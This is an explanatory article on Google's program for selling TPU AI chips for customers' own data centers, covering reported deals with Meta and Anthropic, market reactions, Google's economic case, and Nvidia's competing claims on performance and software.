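# TPU@Premises: Google's sale of its AI chips for customers' own data centers

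## What Google was reported to be offering in November 2025

TPU@Premises is the reported name of a Google program for placing its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in customers' own data centers. For years, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them through Google Cloud. On 24 November 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Google had begun pitching some of those customers on installing TPUs in their own data centers. The customers included Meta and "big financial institutions". Google confirmed on an earnings call in 2026 that it planned to sell TPUs this way, according to Gardizy's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push*, and it delivered the first systems in the second quarter of that year.

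The report drew attention because of what it implied for Nvidia, whose chips run most of the world's AI. Nvidia sells merchant chips, which customers can buy and install where they like. Google had designed the TPU for its own use and rented out part of the supply.

### What a TPU is

A TPU is an AI accelerator, a chip built to speed up AI computation. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* classes it as an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip designed for one kind of job. A TPU's job is multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, each matrix unit in the recent generations has 256 by 256 multiply-accumulators, or 65,536 small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The circuits form a "systolic array," in which each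 one passes its result directly to its neighbor, so the chip does not have to access memory after every step.

Turner explains in *Nvidia shares drop on report of Google challenge in AI chips* that chipmakers created the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells, to speed up the rendering of images, mostly for video games, and that GPUs turned out to suit AI training because they can handle large amounts of data and calculation. A GPU is still more general-purpose than a TPU, which also needs different software. Code for a TPU has to pass through XLA, a compiler that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Google's own developers have long written TPU code in a framework called JAX, while most other AI developers use PyTorch, a framework from Meta that Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning for GPUs.

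Google shares the work of making TPUs with two other companies. The encyclopedia article *Tensor Processing Unit* describes Broadcom as a co-developer that turns Google's architecture and specifications into a manufacturable design, contributes technology such as the high-speed interfaces, and manages fabrication and packaging at outside foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

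TPUs work in large linked groups. Google can connect up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation chips, called Ironwood, in a single pod, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). A customer that wants TPUs on site therefore needs racks of chips, host processors, networking, compilers and system software, as well as a building with enough power and cooling to run them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ironwood is the first generation with which Google competes for other companies' inference work (running finished models for users) by offering chips for sale or rent.

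### Renting against owning

When a company rents TPUs, Google owns, houses and powers the machines and replaces what breaks, while the customer sends its programs and data to Google's data center and pays for use. A company that buys TPUs pays for the equipment and has to find the site, electricity and staff, but its data stay in a building it controls.

*Google works to erode Nvidia’s software advantage with Meta’s help*, a Reuters story from December 2025, reported that Google's early offers to Meta were for an arrangement in between, a managed service in which the customer would install Google's chips and Google would provide operational support. Google had designed the chips to run its own software and models.

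| | Rented in Google Cloud | Google-managed, on the customer's site | Bought outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | Google | Not reported | The customer |
| Who operates it | Google | The customer installs it; Google gives operational support | The customer, or a contractor it hires |
| Where the data sits | Google's data center | The customer's data center | The customer's data center |
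| How Google is paid | Fees over the life of the contract | Not reported | From the sale of the hardware |

Anthropic's deal combines the arrangements in the two outer columns. In October 2025 the AI company announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. Four days after The Information's story, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of these chips and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud. They valued the purchase at about $10 billion and estimated the rental contract at $42 billion, or roughly $25,000 for each chip bought and $70,000 for each chip rented. The rent also has to cover buildings, power and upkeep, which a buyer pays for separately, so the two prices are not directly comparable. On these figures, though, Google can book far more revenue per chip by renting than by selling.

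The phrase "own data center" applies only loosely to this purchase, because Anthropic owns the hardware but other companies do most of the physical work around it. According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom sells the finished racks directly to Anthropic. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, or neocloud, does the cabling, testing and hands-on maintenance. Two cryptocurrency mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, supply the data center infrastructure.

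### The terms in The Information's report

Before November, The Information had already reported that Google was asking small cloud providers to host its chips in their data centers and rent them out. *Google Ramps Up AI Chip Competition with Nvidia*, by Gardizy and Kruppa, cited seven people involved in those talks. The November story, by Amir Efrati, Erin Woo and Anissa Gardizy, was about companies that would run TPUs for their own use. The Information's articles are paywalled, so most of what circulated came from other outlets' summaries, which do not agree on every point.

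Meta is the only prospective customer the summaries name. Reuters' *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports* says that Meta was discussing spending billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027 and renting TPUs from Google Cloud as early as 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, attributes the billions and the 2027 date to one person familiar with the discussions, and Turner also mentions a single unidentified person. The Information's opening cites "people involved in the talks", in the plural, for the broader claim that Google was making the pitch at all, so that claim is better supported than the size or timing of any Meta order.

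It is also unclear whether Meta was going to own any TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Billion-dollar AI chip deal between Google and Meta* wrote of Meta renting TPUs in 2026 "before purchasing them outright in 2027". The Information's subheading referred more cautiously to letting customers run the chips in their data centers, which could equally describe a managed service. Given what Reuters learned in December about the early offers, the cautious wording is the safer guide. Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither Google nor Nvidia replied right away when reporters asked about the story. Reuters was unable to confirm it. By late February 2026, SiliconANGLE wrote, citing The Information, Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar rental deal, but the talks about TPUs for its own data centers had produced no agreement.

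Google made a different argument to banks and trading firms. *Meta, Google discuss TPU deal as Google targets Nvidia’s lead, Information says* (2025), an Investing.com story, reports that Google told prospective clients, from high-frequency trading firms to large financial institutions, that TPUs on their own premises could help them meet strict security and compliance requirements for sensitive data. A firm that may not send certain records to an outside cloud cannot use rented TPUs to process them, however cheap the TPUs are. The strength of this argument depends on how much access Google's staff would have to a system that Google helps operate, which the summaries don't specify. None of the summaries identifies a bank or trading firm, or indicates that one had agreed to anything.

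The Decoder also mentions, in one sentence and without a source, new Google software meant to make TPUs easier to use. Marketing AI Institute's *Google Poses Serious Competition for Nvidia in Chip War* calls it "TPU Command Center" and says it was meant to loosen Nvidia's hold on developers' tools. According to Reuters, more than four million developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and customers had been telling Google that TPUs were harder to adopt because they had historically required a switch from PyTorch to JAX. Google was working on that problem in a separate project called TorchTPU, which Reuters revealed in December. Google's *TorchTPU* has since described the project as a way to run PyTorch natively on TPUs.

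### The remark about 10% of Nvidia's revenue

The most repeated claim in the report was that Google Cloud executives had suggested the effort could help Google capture as much as 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. The Decoder attributes this to someone with knowledge of internal comments. Forbes, in *Here's Why Nvidia Dropped Tuesday*, describes the source as an unnamed person who spoke about conversations between leaders of the cloud business. The figure was therefore a secondhand account of what people inside Google thought might be possible. Google had not published it as a target or given it to investors as a forecast.

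Other reports changed the 10% claim as they repeated it. Reuters' first short item, by Pardesi, had Google discussing "aiming for" 10%, which turns a possibility into a goal. Forbes tied the figure to the business with high-frequency trading firms, while Reuters and The Decoder tied it to the whole push to get TPUs into customers' data centers. Tom's Hardware credited Reuters with a figure of 10% of Nvidia's *data center* revenue. Business Today's *New report claims Meta to spend billions on Google chips* (2025) printed the same version, as did SiliconANGLE three months later. Both Reuters stories give the figure as 10% of Nvidia's revenue, not of its data center revenue. The Decoder, Investing.com and Forbes do too, and that is very probably what The Information wrote.

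Even in that form the remark is vague. The summaries give no year, and because Nvidia is growing fast, a tenth of its revenue would be a different sum in 2028 than in 2025. It is also unclear whether rental income from TPUs in Google's cloud would count alongside sales, and whether the executives meant taking revenue from Nvidia or building a business one tenth of Nvidia's size, which Google could do in a growing market without Nvidia losing any orders. Under any of these readings, the revenue would be billions of dollars a year.

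The summaries omit other terms a buyer would want to know. Pardesi describes Google as presenting TPUs as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips, but gives no price for a chip or a rack. The summaries give a rough value for the deal discussed with Meta, but not the number of chips. They also don't indicate which generation of TPU Google would deliver in 2027, who would repair failed hardware, or how long Google would update the software. Repairs and updates matter more for a TPU than for a GPU, because a TPU's owner depends on Google for much of the software that makes the chip usable.

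### The share price reaction

Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 6% on Monday 24 November, before The Information published its TPU report, so the report did not cause the rise. Investing.com dates the story to Monday evening, and the first price moves that Investing.com and Bloomberg connect with it came in after-hours trading. *Why Alphabet Stock Just Popped* (Smith, 2025) reported that the shares were up 6% by 10:40 that morning in New York and attributed the gain to good reviews of Google's new Gemini 3 model and an analyst's upgrade. The Associated Press's account of the day, carried by Newsday (2025), also credited Gemini for the closing gain of 6.3% and did not mention TPUs. Nvidia's shares rose that day as well.

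For Tuesday, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) gives prices shortly after the opening, and its later *Stock Market Update* (2025) gives the close. The table's percentages for Monday evening and Tuesday all measure the change from Monday's close, so they are not cumulative.

| Time (New York) | Alphabet | Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 24 November, close | +6.3% | +2.1% | Newsday |
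| Monday, after hours | +2.1%, at most +2.7% | −1.8%, at most −2.7% | Investing.com, Turner |
| Tuesday 25 November, before the opening | more than +4% | −3.2% | Reuters |
| Tuesday, 10:05 a.m. | +2.3% | −5.5% | *Stock Market Update* |
| Tuesday, close | +1.6% | −2.6% | *Stock Market Update* |

The after-hours moves are probably the best measure of the report's effect, since they followed it directly and little else had time to influence prices. By Tuesday, other factors were also affecting the shares. Fortune (2025) still attributed Alphabet's rise to enthusiasm for Gemini 3, and Nvidia had publicly replied that it was "a generation ahead of the industry". Nvidia fell on Tuesday even though the wider market gained 0.9%, but because its shares had risen on Monday, they finished only about half a percent below their level of the previous Friday.

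Meta's shares closed 3.8% higher on Tuesday. In South Korea, where Tuesday's trading began on Monday evening New York time, IsuPetasys, which supplies circuit boards to Alphabet, jumped 18%. AMD, a distant second to Nvidia in selling GPUs, fell almost 10% early on Tuesday and closed down 4.2%. It did worse than Nvidia, perhaps because investors thought that buyers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia could now choose Google's chips instead of AMD's.

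## Google's case for selling TPUs, and what it has sold so far

Google had not yet said publicly that it would sell TPUs when Alphabet's and Nvidia's shares moved in November 2025. During 2026, its executives gave their reasons for selling them, mostly on Alphabet's quarterly earnings calls and at a Goldman Sachs investor conference in September. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, gave most of the explanation. They argued that selling TPUs would let Google reach customers who will not move their work to its cloud, that these customers would get a complete system, and that TPUs earn back their cost faster than GPUs.

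### Customers who want the machines on site

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai told investors on 29 April that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". He said that demand was coming from AI labs, capital markets firms and high-performance computing, and that Google aimed to expand the market it could address. His main example was trading firms, which he said run demanding AI workloads and had wanted the TPUs in their own buildings.

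On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Google would price the TPUs it sold, given that it already earns a high return by renting them out on multiyear contracts. On SemiAnalysis's estimates for Anthropic, Google takes in almost three times as much from a rented chip as from a sold one. Google gives up that larger sum when it sells to a customer who would otherwise have rented, though it saves the cost of housing and powering the chip. If the customer would never have used the cloud, the sale is additional business.

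Pichai answered that Google was "opportunistic" about sales and judged them by the return on the capital it invested. He added that sales give Google economies of scale, which help it pay for the next generation of chips. The second argument is probably better, because it applies even to customers who might have rented instead. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many Google makes, so each extra unit lowers the design cost per chip.

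Pichai also said that Google was short of computing capacity and that Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. He did not say whether Google lacked chips or the buildings and electricity to run them. If chips are scarce, every TPU Google sells is one it cannot rent out or use itself. But if buildings and power are scarce, Google can make money by selling TPUs that it could not have run in its own data centers.

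### Selling a system

On the October 2026 earnings call, Kurian said Google is "selling much more than just a chip" because a TPU system consists of hardware, system software and compilers, assembled together with optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

A buyer gets parts that Google has already made work together at very large scale for its own Gemini models. The TPU 8t, the training chip that Google introduced in April 2026, works in pods of up to 9,600 chips, and few companies could design the network for such a machine themselves. Google earns more from selling a system than a chip, and the buyer stays dependent on its compilers and updates. The argument for buying a complete system from Google is weaker against Nvidia, which also sells complete racks. Pichai said in April that Google would be among the first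 clouds to offer one of them, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

Kurian also told the Goldman Sachs conference that Google offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. He doesn't give a baseline in the quoted remarks, but Pichai gave the same 80% figure in April for the improvement of the TPU 8i, the inference chip, over the previous TPU generation. Kurian was therefore probably comparing Google's new chips with its old ones, and a buyer can't use his figures to judge whether a TPU is better value than a current Nvidia GPU.

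### The payback argument

At the same conference, Kurian said, "Our payback period on AI servers, in aggregate, is less than two years," meaning that the servers earn back what Google spent on them within that time (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). He put the period for Google's own chips at half that for GPUs, and said that most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts is in five-year commitments. If these figures are right, a rented TPU server earns back its cost well before a five-year contract ends, and the later payments, less running costs, are profit.

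Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, concludes that TPU servers pay back in less than a year. That would be about half the two-year figure, but that figure covers TPU and GPU servers together, whereas Kurian said that TPUs take half as long as GPUs to pay back.

The difference is easy to work out. Suppose that GPUs pay back in *G* years and TPUs in *G*/2, and that Google spends a share *w* of its server budget on TPUs. Each dollar of the budget then earns

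2*w*/*G* + (1 − *w*)/*G* = (1 + *w*)/*G* dollars a year,

so the payback period for all the servers together is *G*/(1 + *w*). If that period is two years, GPUs take 2(1 + *w*) years and TPUs take 1 + *w* years.

| Share of server spending on TPUs | TPU payback | GPU payback |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 75% | 1.75 years | 3.5 years |

Kurian said "less than" two years, so all of these periods could be shorter. The TPU period could be under a year, but his figures don't show that it is.

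Kurian's payback figures are for Google, and he gave none for a buyer. Google pays for the design and manufacture of a TPU, but when it buys a GPU it also pays Nvidia's profit margin. Part of the gap in payback therefore reflects Nvidia's prices rather than the chips' performance. A company that buys a TPU system pays a margin to Google, which Nowak put at 30% of the sale price in an August research note. A neocloud can rent the system out, as Google does. A bank that uses it for its own models collects no rent, so its payback depends on what it would otherwise have spent on GPUs or cloud services, and on how heavily it uses the machines.

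By itself, a fast payback on rented TPUs is a reason for Google to rent out as many as it can, and only indirectly a reason to sell them. If TPUs cost Google much less than GPUs for similar work, Google can charge less than Nvidia and still make a profit.

### What Google has reported since April 2026

Google had signed its first sales before Pichai announced them. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the April call that Google Cloud's backlog, which is contracted revenue it has yet to book, had nearly doubled in one quarter to $462 billion. She attributed the increase to strong demand for AI products and the inclusion of TPU hardware sales. She said most of the backlog came from ordinary cloud contracts, but did not give the hardware's share. Google would book a small percentage of the hardware revenue in 2026 and "the vast majority" in 2027, she said, with the amounts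 varying from quarter to quarter depending on when the hardware shipped.

The first systems reached customers in the second quarter. Ashkenazi said on the July call that Google had begun to book a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and still expected more in 2027 (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). She did not describe the terms or name the customers, which could be companies, governments or other cloud providers. Management expected TPU sales to put pressure on Google Cloud's margins in the short term, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

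Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. In October, Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to that growth but gave no figure. He said Google Cloud Platform, the rental business, had produced the vast majority of the revenue, and that growth without TPU systems was also very strong.

TPU systems brought in roughly $3 billion in the third quarter if the rest of Google's Cloud business grew 82%, as total Cloud revenue had in the second quarter, when TPU sales were still small. At that rate, the rest of the business would have brought in about $27.6 billion of the third quarter's revenue. The true TPU figure could be well above or below $3 billion, because nobody outside Google knows how fast the rest grew. But it is unlikely to be much more than $6 billion, since total Cloud revenue rose by only $5.9 billion from the second quarter.

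A contribution of that size would fit with what Ashkenazi said in April, since a small percentage of very large contracts can still be billions of dollars. Operating income rose from 33% of Cloud revenue in the first quarter to about 36% in the third, so the expected pressure on margins did not show in the overall result. Profitable growth in other parts of the business may have offset it.

In an August note that IEEE ComSoc quotes, Nowak forecast Google's sales of TPU systems by the power they draw: 0.3 gigawatts for the last six months of 2026, rising to 3.2 gigawatts for 2027 and 4.2 for 2028. He put the revenue at $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or roughly $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the forecast for the second half of 2026 comes to about $8 billion. These are one analyst's numbers, and nearly all of the sales in them are still to come.

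### Who has agreed to what

At the September conference, Kurian said Google makes money from TPUs by renting them out in its own cloud, selling systems for customers' data centers, and selling them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google has since also announced a partnership with Oracle. The table groups the known deals by what the two sides agreed and compares each with the November 2025 offer of TPUs for customers' own data centers.

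| Arrangement | Customer or partner | Terms made public | Does it match the November 2025 offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs rented in Google's cloud | Meta, February 2026 | A multibillion-dollar contract, as reported | No |
| Systems delivered to customers' data centers | Unnamed, from the second quarter of 2026 | None | Yes, as far as Google has described it |
| Systems sold directly to an AI lab | Anthropic | About $10 billion for 400,000 chips, as Patel and colleagues estimated | Mostly, but other companies house and maintain the machines |
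| Systems offered through other cloud companies | Oracle from 2027, the Blackstone-backed Crux AI, some neoclouds | None | No, because the end user still rents |
| A reported plan to buy | OpenAI | None | Unknown |

Only the deliveries to unnamed customers clearly match the offer. Anthropic may be one of those customers, so the second and third rows could partly describe the same machines. Kurian named Anthropic as a company that Google sells systems to directly, but Patel and colleagues reported that Broadcom sells Anthropic the finished racks. If Broadcom is the seller, some of Anthropic's payments may never appear in Google Cloud's revenue.

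Google's agreements with Oracle and Crux AI also extend the reach of TPUs. Companies that already run their work in Oracle's cloud will be able to use TPUs without becoming Google Cloud customers. Oracle has built its AI clusters from Nvidia and AMD chips and has no AI accelerator of its own to protect. Haranas's account of the October call includes both agreements but no prices or quantities. The neoclouds Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave all turned down Google's chips.

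OpenAI's reported plan is the least certain of the deals, because the terms are unknown and both companies declined to comment. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that having TPUs as a credible alternative had already saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia chips, before it had used any TPUs.

It is unclear whether Meta has any TPUs in its own data centers. The February 2026 contract covered only rented chips. Meta could be one of the customers Ashkenazi did not name in July, but none of Ashkenazi, Pichai or Kurian has said so. Evidence that Meta runs its models on TPUs would not show that it has the chips in its own data centers, because Meta can use TPUs in Google's cloud.

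The financial firms so prominent in the original pitch are almost as hard to identify. In April, Pichai named one TPU customer from the industry, Hudson River Trading, an algorithmic trading firm. He named it just before announcing the deliveries to customers' data centers, which makes it sound like a buyer, but he did not say whether it rents or owns its TPUs. He also mentioned Citi Wealth, part of the bank Citigroup, but as a user of Gemini Enterprise, Google's software for building AI agents. Google's executives have not named any bank as an owner of TPUs.

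Google's customer counts are not much help here, because most of the customers are probably renters. In October, Kurian spoke of more than 100 "significant TPU customers". Less than two weeks later, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) mentioned "nearly 100", including trading firms, retailers and universities. Kurian said that these customers start on Google Cloud Platform, and he presented their move to TPU systems as future growth.

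### The TPU 8tx and the regulated buyer

In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a chip for regulated companies and governments that want to run AI models and agents alongside their most sensitive data. Google had already been courting these buyers with its argument about security and compliance. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8tx as a system for "secure and confidential inference", also suited to small-scale training.

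"Confidential" refers here to confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data in memory to compute with it. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine can then read it. In confidential computing, the hardware isolates the protected program and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot access. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of which software is running, and the customer can check this statement before sending any data, a process called attestation.

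A bank might want confidential computing even in its own building. If Google helps operate the system, its engineers may need access to the machines, and confidential computing would let them do maintenance without being able to read the bank's records. It can also protect a model's owner. When an AI company lets a customer run its model on site, the customer could copy the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Encrypted memory makes copying them much harder.

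A TPU's host processor receives a user's request, prepares the data and passes them to the TPU, so anyone who could read the host's memory would see the data even if the TPU were fully protected. The most likely reason Google paired the 8tx with AMD server processors is that they can encrypt each virtual machine's memory separately and support attestation. They also run the x86 software that most corporate data centers already use, whereas software for Google's own Axion processors has to be built for Arm.

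The buyer still has to trust the companies that designed the chips. Confidential computing also doesn't stop an authorized employee from misusing the data, or a model from revealing the data in its answers. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated similar protections on earlier processors, which is a particular concern for an AI company whose model runs in a customer's building. Google lists the 8tx as "coming soon", so none of the sales it has reported so far can have depended on it.

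## Nvidia's case and how it has responded

Nvidia answered The Information's report the next day, 25 November 2025, in a post on X that Fortune (2025) and Tom's Hardware quote. The company said it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google with chips. It called itself a generation ahead of the industry and said its platform was the only one that runs every AI model "everywhere computing is done". It also claimed "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility" than application-specific chips such as the TPU. Fungibility means that an owner can move a chip from one job to another, or rent or sell it to someone with different needs. A company buying chips today can't know what kind of model it will be running in four years, so on this argument a general-purpose chip is the safer purchase.

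Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar argument on an earnings call on 19 November, before the TPU report came out. Asked about application-specific chips, he said that AI work is varied and complex and that Nvidia's architecture supports all of its models and platforms, according to the summary in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia was still stressing versatility a year later, calling the Vera Rubin NVL72 "the most versatile and advanced computing platform ever" in its November 2026 results release.

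Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now interim chief executive, led the earnings call the following week. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that she told investors Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. Hyperscalers had brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous system, Grace Blackwell, required.

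### Performance and cost

Nvidia's post did not say by what measure the company was a generation ahead. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published what it called the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the chip with Nvidia's B200 and B300, both from the Blackwell generation. All three chips ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight language model, in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) long and answers about 1,000. The costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a very large buyer would pay to own and run each chip.

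| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

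Nvidia's chips were faster across most of the range, but Ironwood was usually cheaper for the same work. Its best result came at the slow, heavily loaded setting in the table's third row, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Ironwood generated only 5% more tokens than the B200 there, so most of its advantage over that chip must come from the B200's estimated hourly cost, which works out to about 43% higher.

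That makes the result sensitive to price. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, and their ratios imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer. If the B200's cost stayed the same, Ironwood would lose its advantage once it cost about $1.82 an hour in the setting that favors it most, or about $1.48 when each user gets 100 tokens per second. A bank with a few racks would probably pay more per hour than a very large buyer for either company's chips, and Nvidia could narrow the gap by cutting prices.

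Nvidia led in two cases that matter to buyers. Its Blackwell chips can compute in FP4, a four-bit number format that is faster but somewhat lowers output quality, and Ironwood has no hardware for it. Nvidia also led when its larger GB300 NVL72 system used disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads the prompts and another writes the answers. At moderate response times, it delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, even though the comparison used Google's lower internal cost for the TPU. Google uses disaggregated serving for Gemini, but in September it had not finished optimizing the software for outside customers.

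The test covered only one model. Google had picked it for developing its new software, and engineers from Google and the startup Inferact had put hundreds of hours into tuning it. The prompts were random, whereas real users often send overlapping text that a system can store and reuse. The test did not measure training or include the systems a buyer would now compare, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's eighth-generation TPUs. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Ibarra and colleagues forecast that the TPU 8i, which does have FP4 hardware, will be competitive with Vera Rubin.

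HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026) reports a second result, in circulation since October, in which Ironwood reached 700 tokens per second in tests with the vLLM inference engine, ahead of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Without the model, the number of chips or the cost, buyers can't tell much from this figure about which system is the better buy. Overall, the evidence supports a speed lead for Nvidia's Blackwell generation at most settings, but not a lead of a whole generation, and Ironwood often costs less per token.

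### Why CUDA code does not run on a TPU

Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real protection has always come from the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips, not from the chips themselves. Buyers switching to TPUs notice the difference in software first.

In a PyTorch model written for an Nvidia GPU, the instruction `model.to("cuda")` moves the model into the GPU's memory. For each later operation, PyTorch checks which device holds the data and calls a kernel, a small program that performs the operation on that type of chip. Nvidia's kernels consist of instructions for its own processors, which divide the work among thousands of parallel threads. A TPU can't execute those instructions. It needs a program that the XLA compiler produces for its matrix units, so every operation needs a second implementation.

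Google can supply the common operations, such as matrix multiplication, once for everybody. Custom kernels, which companies write in CUDA to speed up their most time-consuming steps, are harder to port because they split up and move data in ways that suit a GPU's memory and not a TPU's. Somebody has to redesign them for the TPU, usually in Pallas, Google's tool for writing TPU kernels. Code that spreads a model over many chips also has to use the TPU's network instead of Nvidia's.

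PyTorch normally works in "eager" mode, running each operation as the program reaches it, so developers can inspect results along the way. XLA, by contrast, works best when it can compile a long sequence of operations in advance for data of a known size. If the size changes, XLA may have to compile again while the program waits.

Google's first bridge between the two, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. Simpson (2026) writes in *Introducing TorchTPU* that it had no eager mode, compiled slowly and forced developers to alter their source code. A later tool, TorchAX, let developers keep their PyTorch models but translated the operations into JAX, which did the computing. Ibarra and colleagues found that the translation layers caused many problems of their own.

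### What the PyTorch versions of SGLang and vLLM change

TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released as open source in October 2026, lets PyTorch run on TPUs without going through JAX. PyTorch treats the TPU as an ordinary device and sends operations straight to Google's software for it. Google wrote on its developer blog that its goal was for developers to be able to change the device to "tpu" and run an existing training loop without altering its core logic. Simpson reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, ran this way. This greatly weakens Nvidia's claim to be the only platform that runs every model, at least for published PyTorch models.

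Most companies serve a finished model through an inference engine rather than directly in PyTorch. The engine groups users' requests, assigns them to chips and manages the memory that holds each conversation. vLLM and SGLang are the two main open-source engines. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS (2026). Until October, SGLang's TPU version was a separate engine written in JAX, while vLLM's relied on TorchAX or on models rewritten in JAX.

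Both engines now have PyTorch-native versions for TPUs. A bank that already serves a model with vLLM on GPUs can try a TPU while keeping the engine, the interface for its applications and much of the model code. The engines' maintainers can also reuse more of their work, which should shorten the wait for new models on TPUs. Faster support for new models has been one of Nvidia's practical advantages, because both projects have concentrated on having them ready for its chips on the day of release. HardverFokusz.hu reports a 2027 target for release-day support on TPUs.

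Meta is the most prominent user so far. It serves AI models in production on TPUs through the new version of SGLang, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. This is better evidence than a benchmark would be that the software can handle real traffic. But Meta created PyTorch and helped write TorchTPU, so its success does not show how easily a company with a small engineering team could do the same. Despite the article's headline, it is still unclear whether any of these TPUs are in Meta's own data centers.

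Companies moving to TPUs still have to rewrite a good deal of code. TorchTPU's developers warn that changing "cuda" to "tpu" will not give peak speed. A company's own CUDA kernels need TPU versions. Existing Pallas kernels can mostly carry over from the JAX engines, but some need adapting. SGLang's documentation lists disaggregated serving among the features of its TPU version, but some features are experimental, and which ones work together depends on the model and on how the chips are connected.

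Some models also fit the hardware badly. Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 by 256, and when a model's matrices are narrower, the compiler fills the rest of the block with zeros. The attention layers in Meta's small Llama 3 8B model use vectors of 128 numbers, so at least half of the circuits do useless work during those multiplications. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use vectors of 64, so at most a quarter of the circuits do useful work. GPUs use smaller blocks and lose little in either case.

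Engineers can recover some of this. Ibarra and colleagues describe a test in which a new memory layout removed such padding, doubled the space for users' conversations and cut the median wait for a first token by 95%. But they estimate that a model with convenient dimensions needs weeks of tuning, and that one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels just to match GPUs. Nvidia could therefore defend the narrower claim that new models usually run well on its chips sooner than on TPUs.

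### Availability and resale value

Nvidia's claim to be everywhere is easier to accept. All the large clouds, including Google's, offer its chips, and server makers will deliver them to almost any company's building. Google is selling TPUs to a select group of customers, and the chips will not reach Oracle's cloud until 2027. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*, customers have taken so much of the supply that Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs.

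The claim that GPUs keep their value better is harder to test. The reasoning is sound, because a chip that handles more kinds of model has more potential users. Qwen3.5 illustrates the risk for a TPU owner. Some of its layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention, and engineers had to write and then repeatedly improve TPU code for it before the model ran efficiently. But the first TPU systems reached data centers other than Google's only in 2026, so there are hardly any used ones to compare with used GPUs on price.

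Even if models stay the same, an older GPU also loses value when its successor does the same work for less money. Nvidia releases a new platform about once a year, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. TPU owners face the same problem. Google announced four new TPU systems in 2026, as Vahdat notes.

### Investments in customers and credit support

According to investingLive's summary of The Information's November 2025 story, Nvidia was also "offering investments and deals to lock in major clients like Anthropic and OpenAI" as TPUs gained ground.

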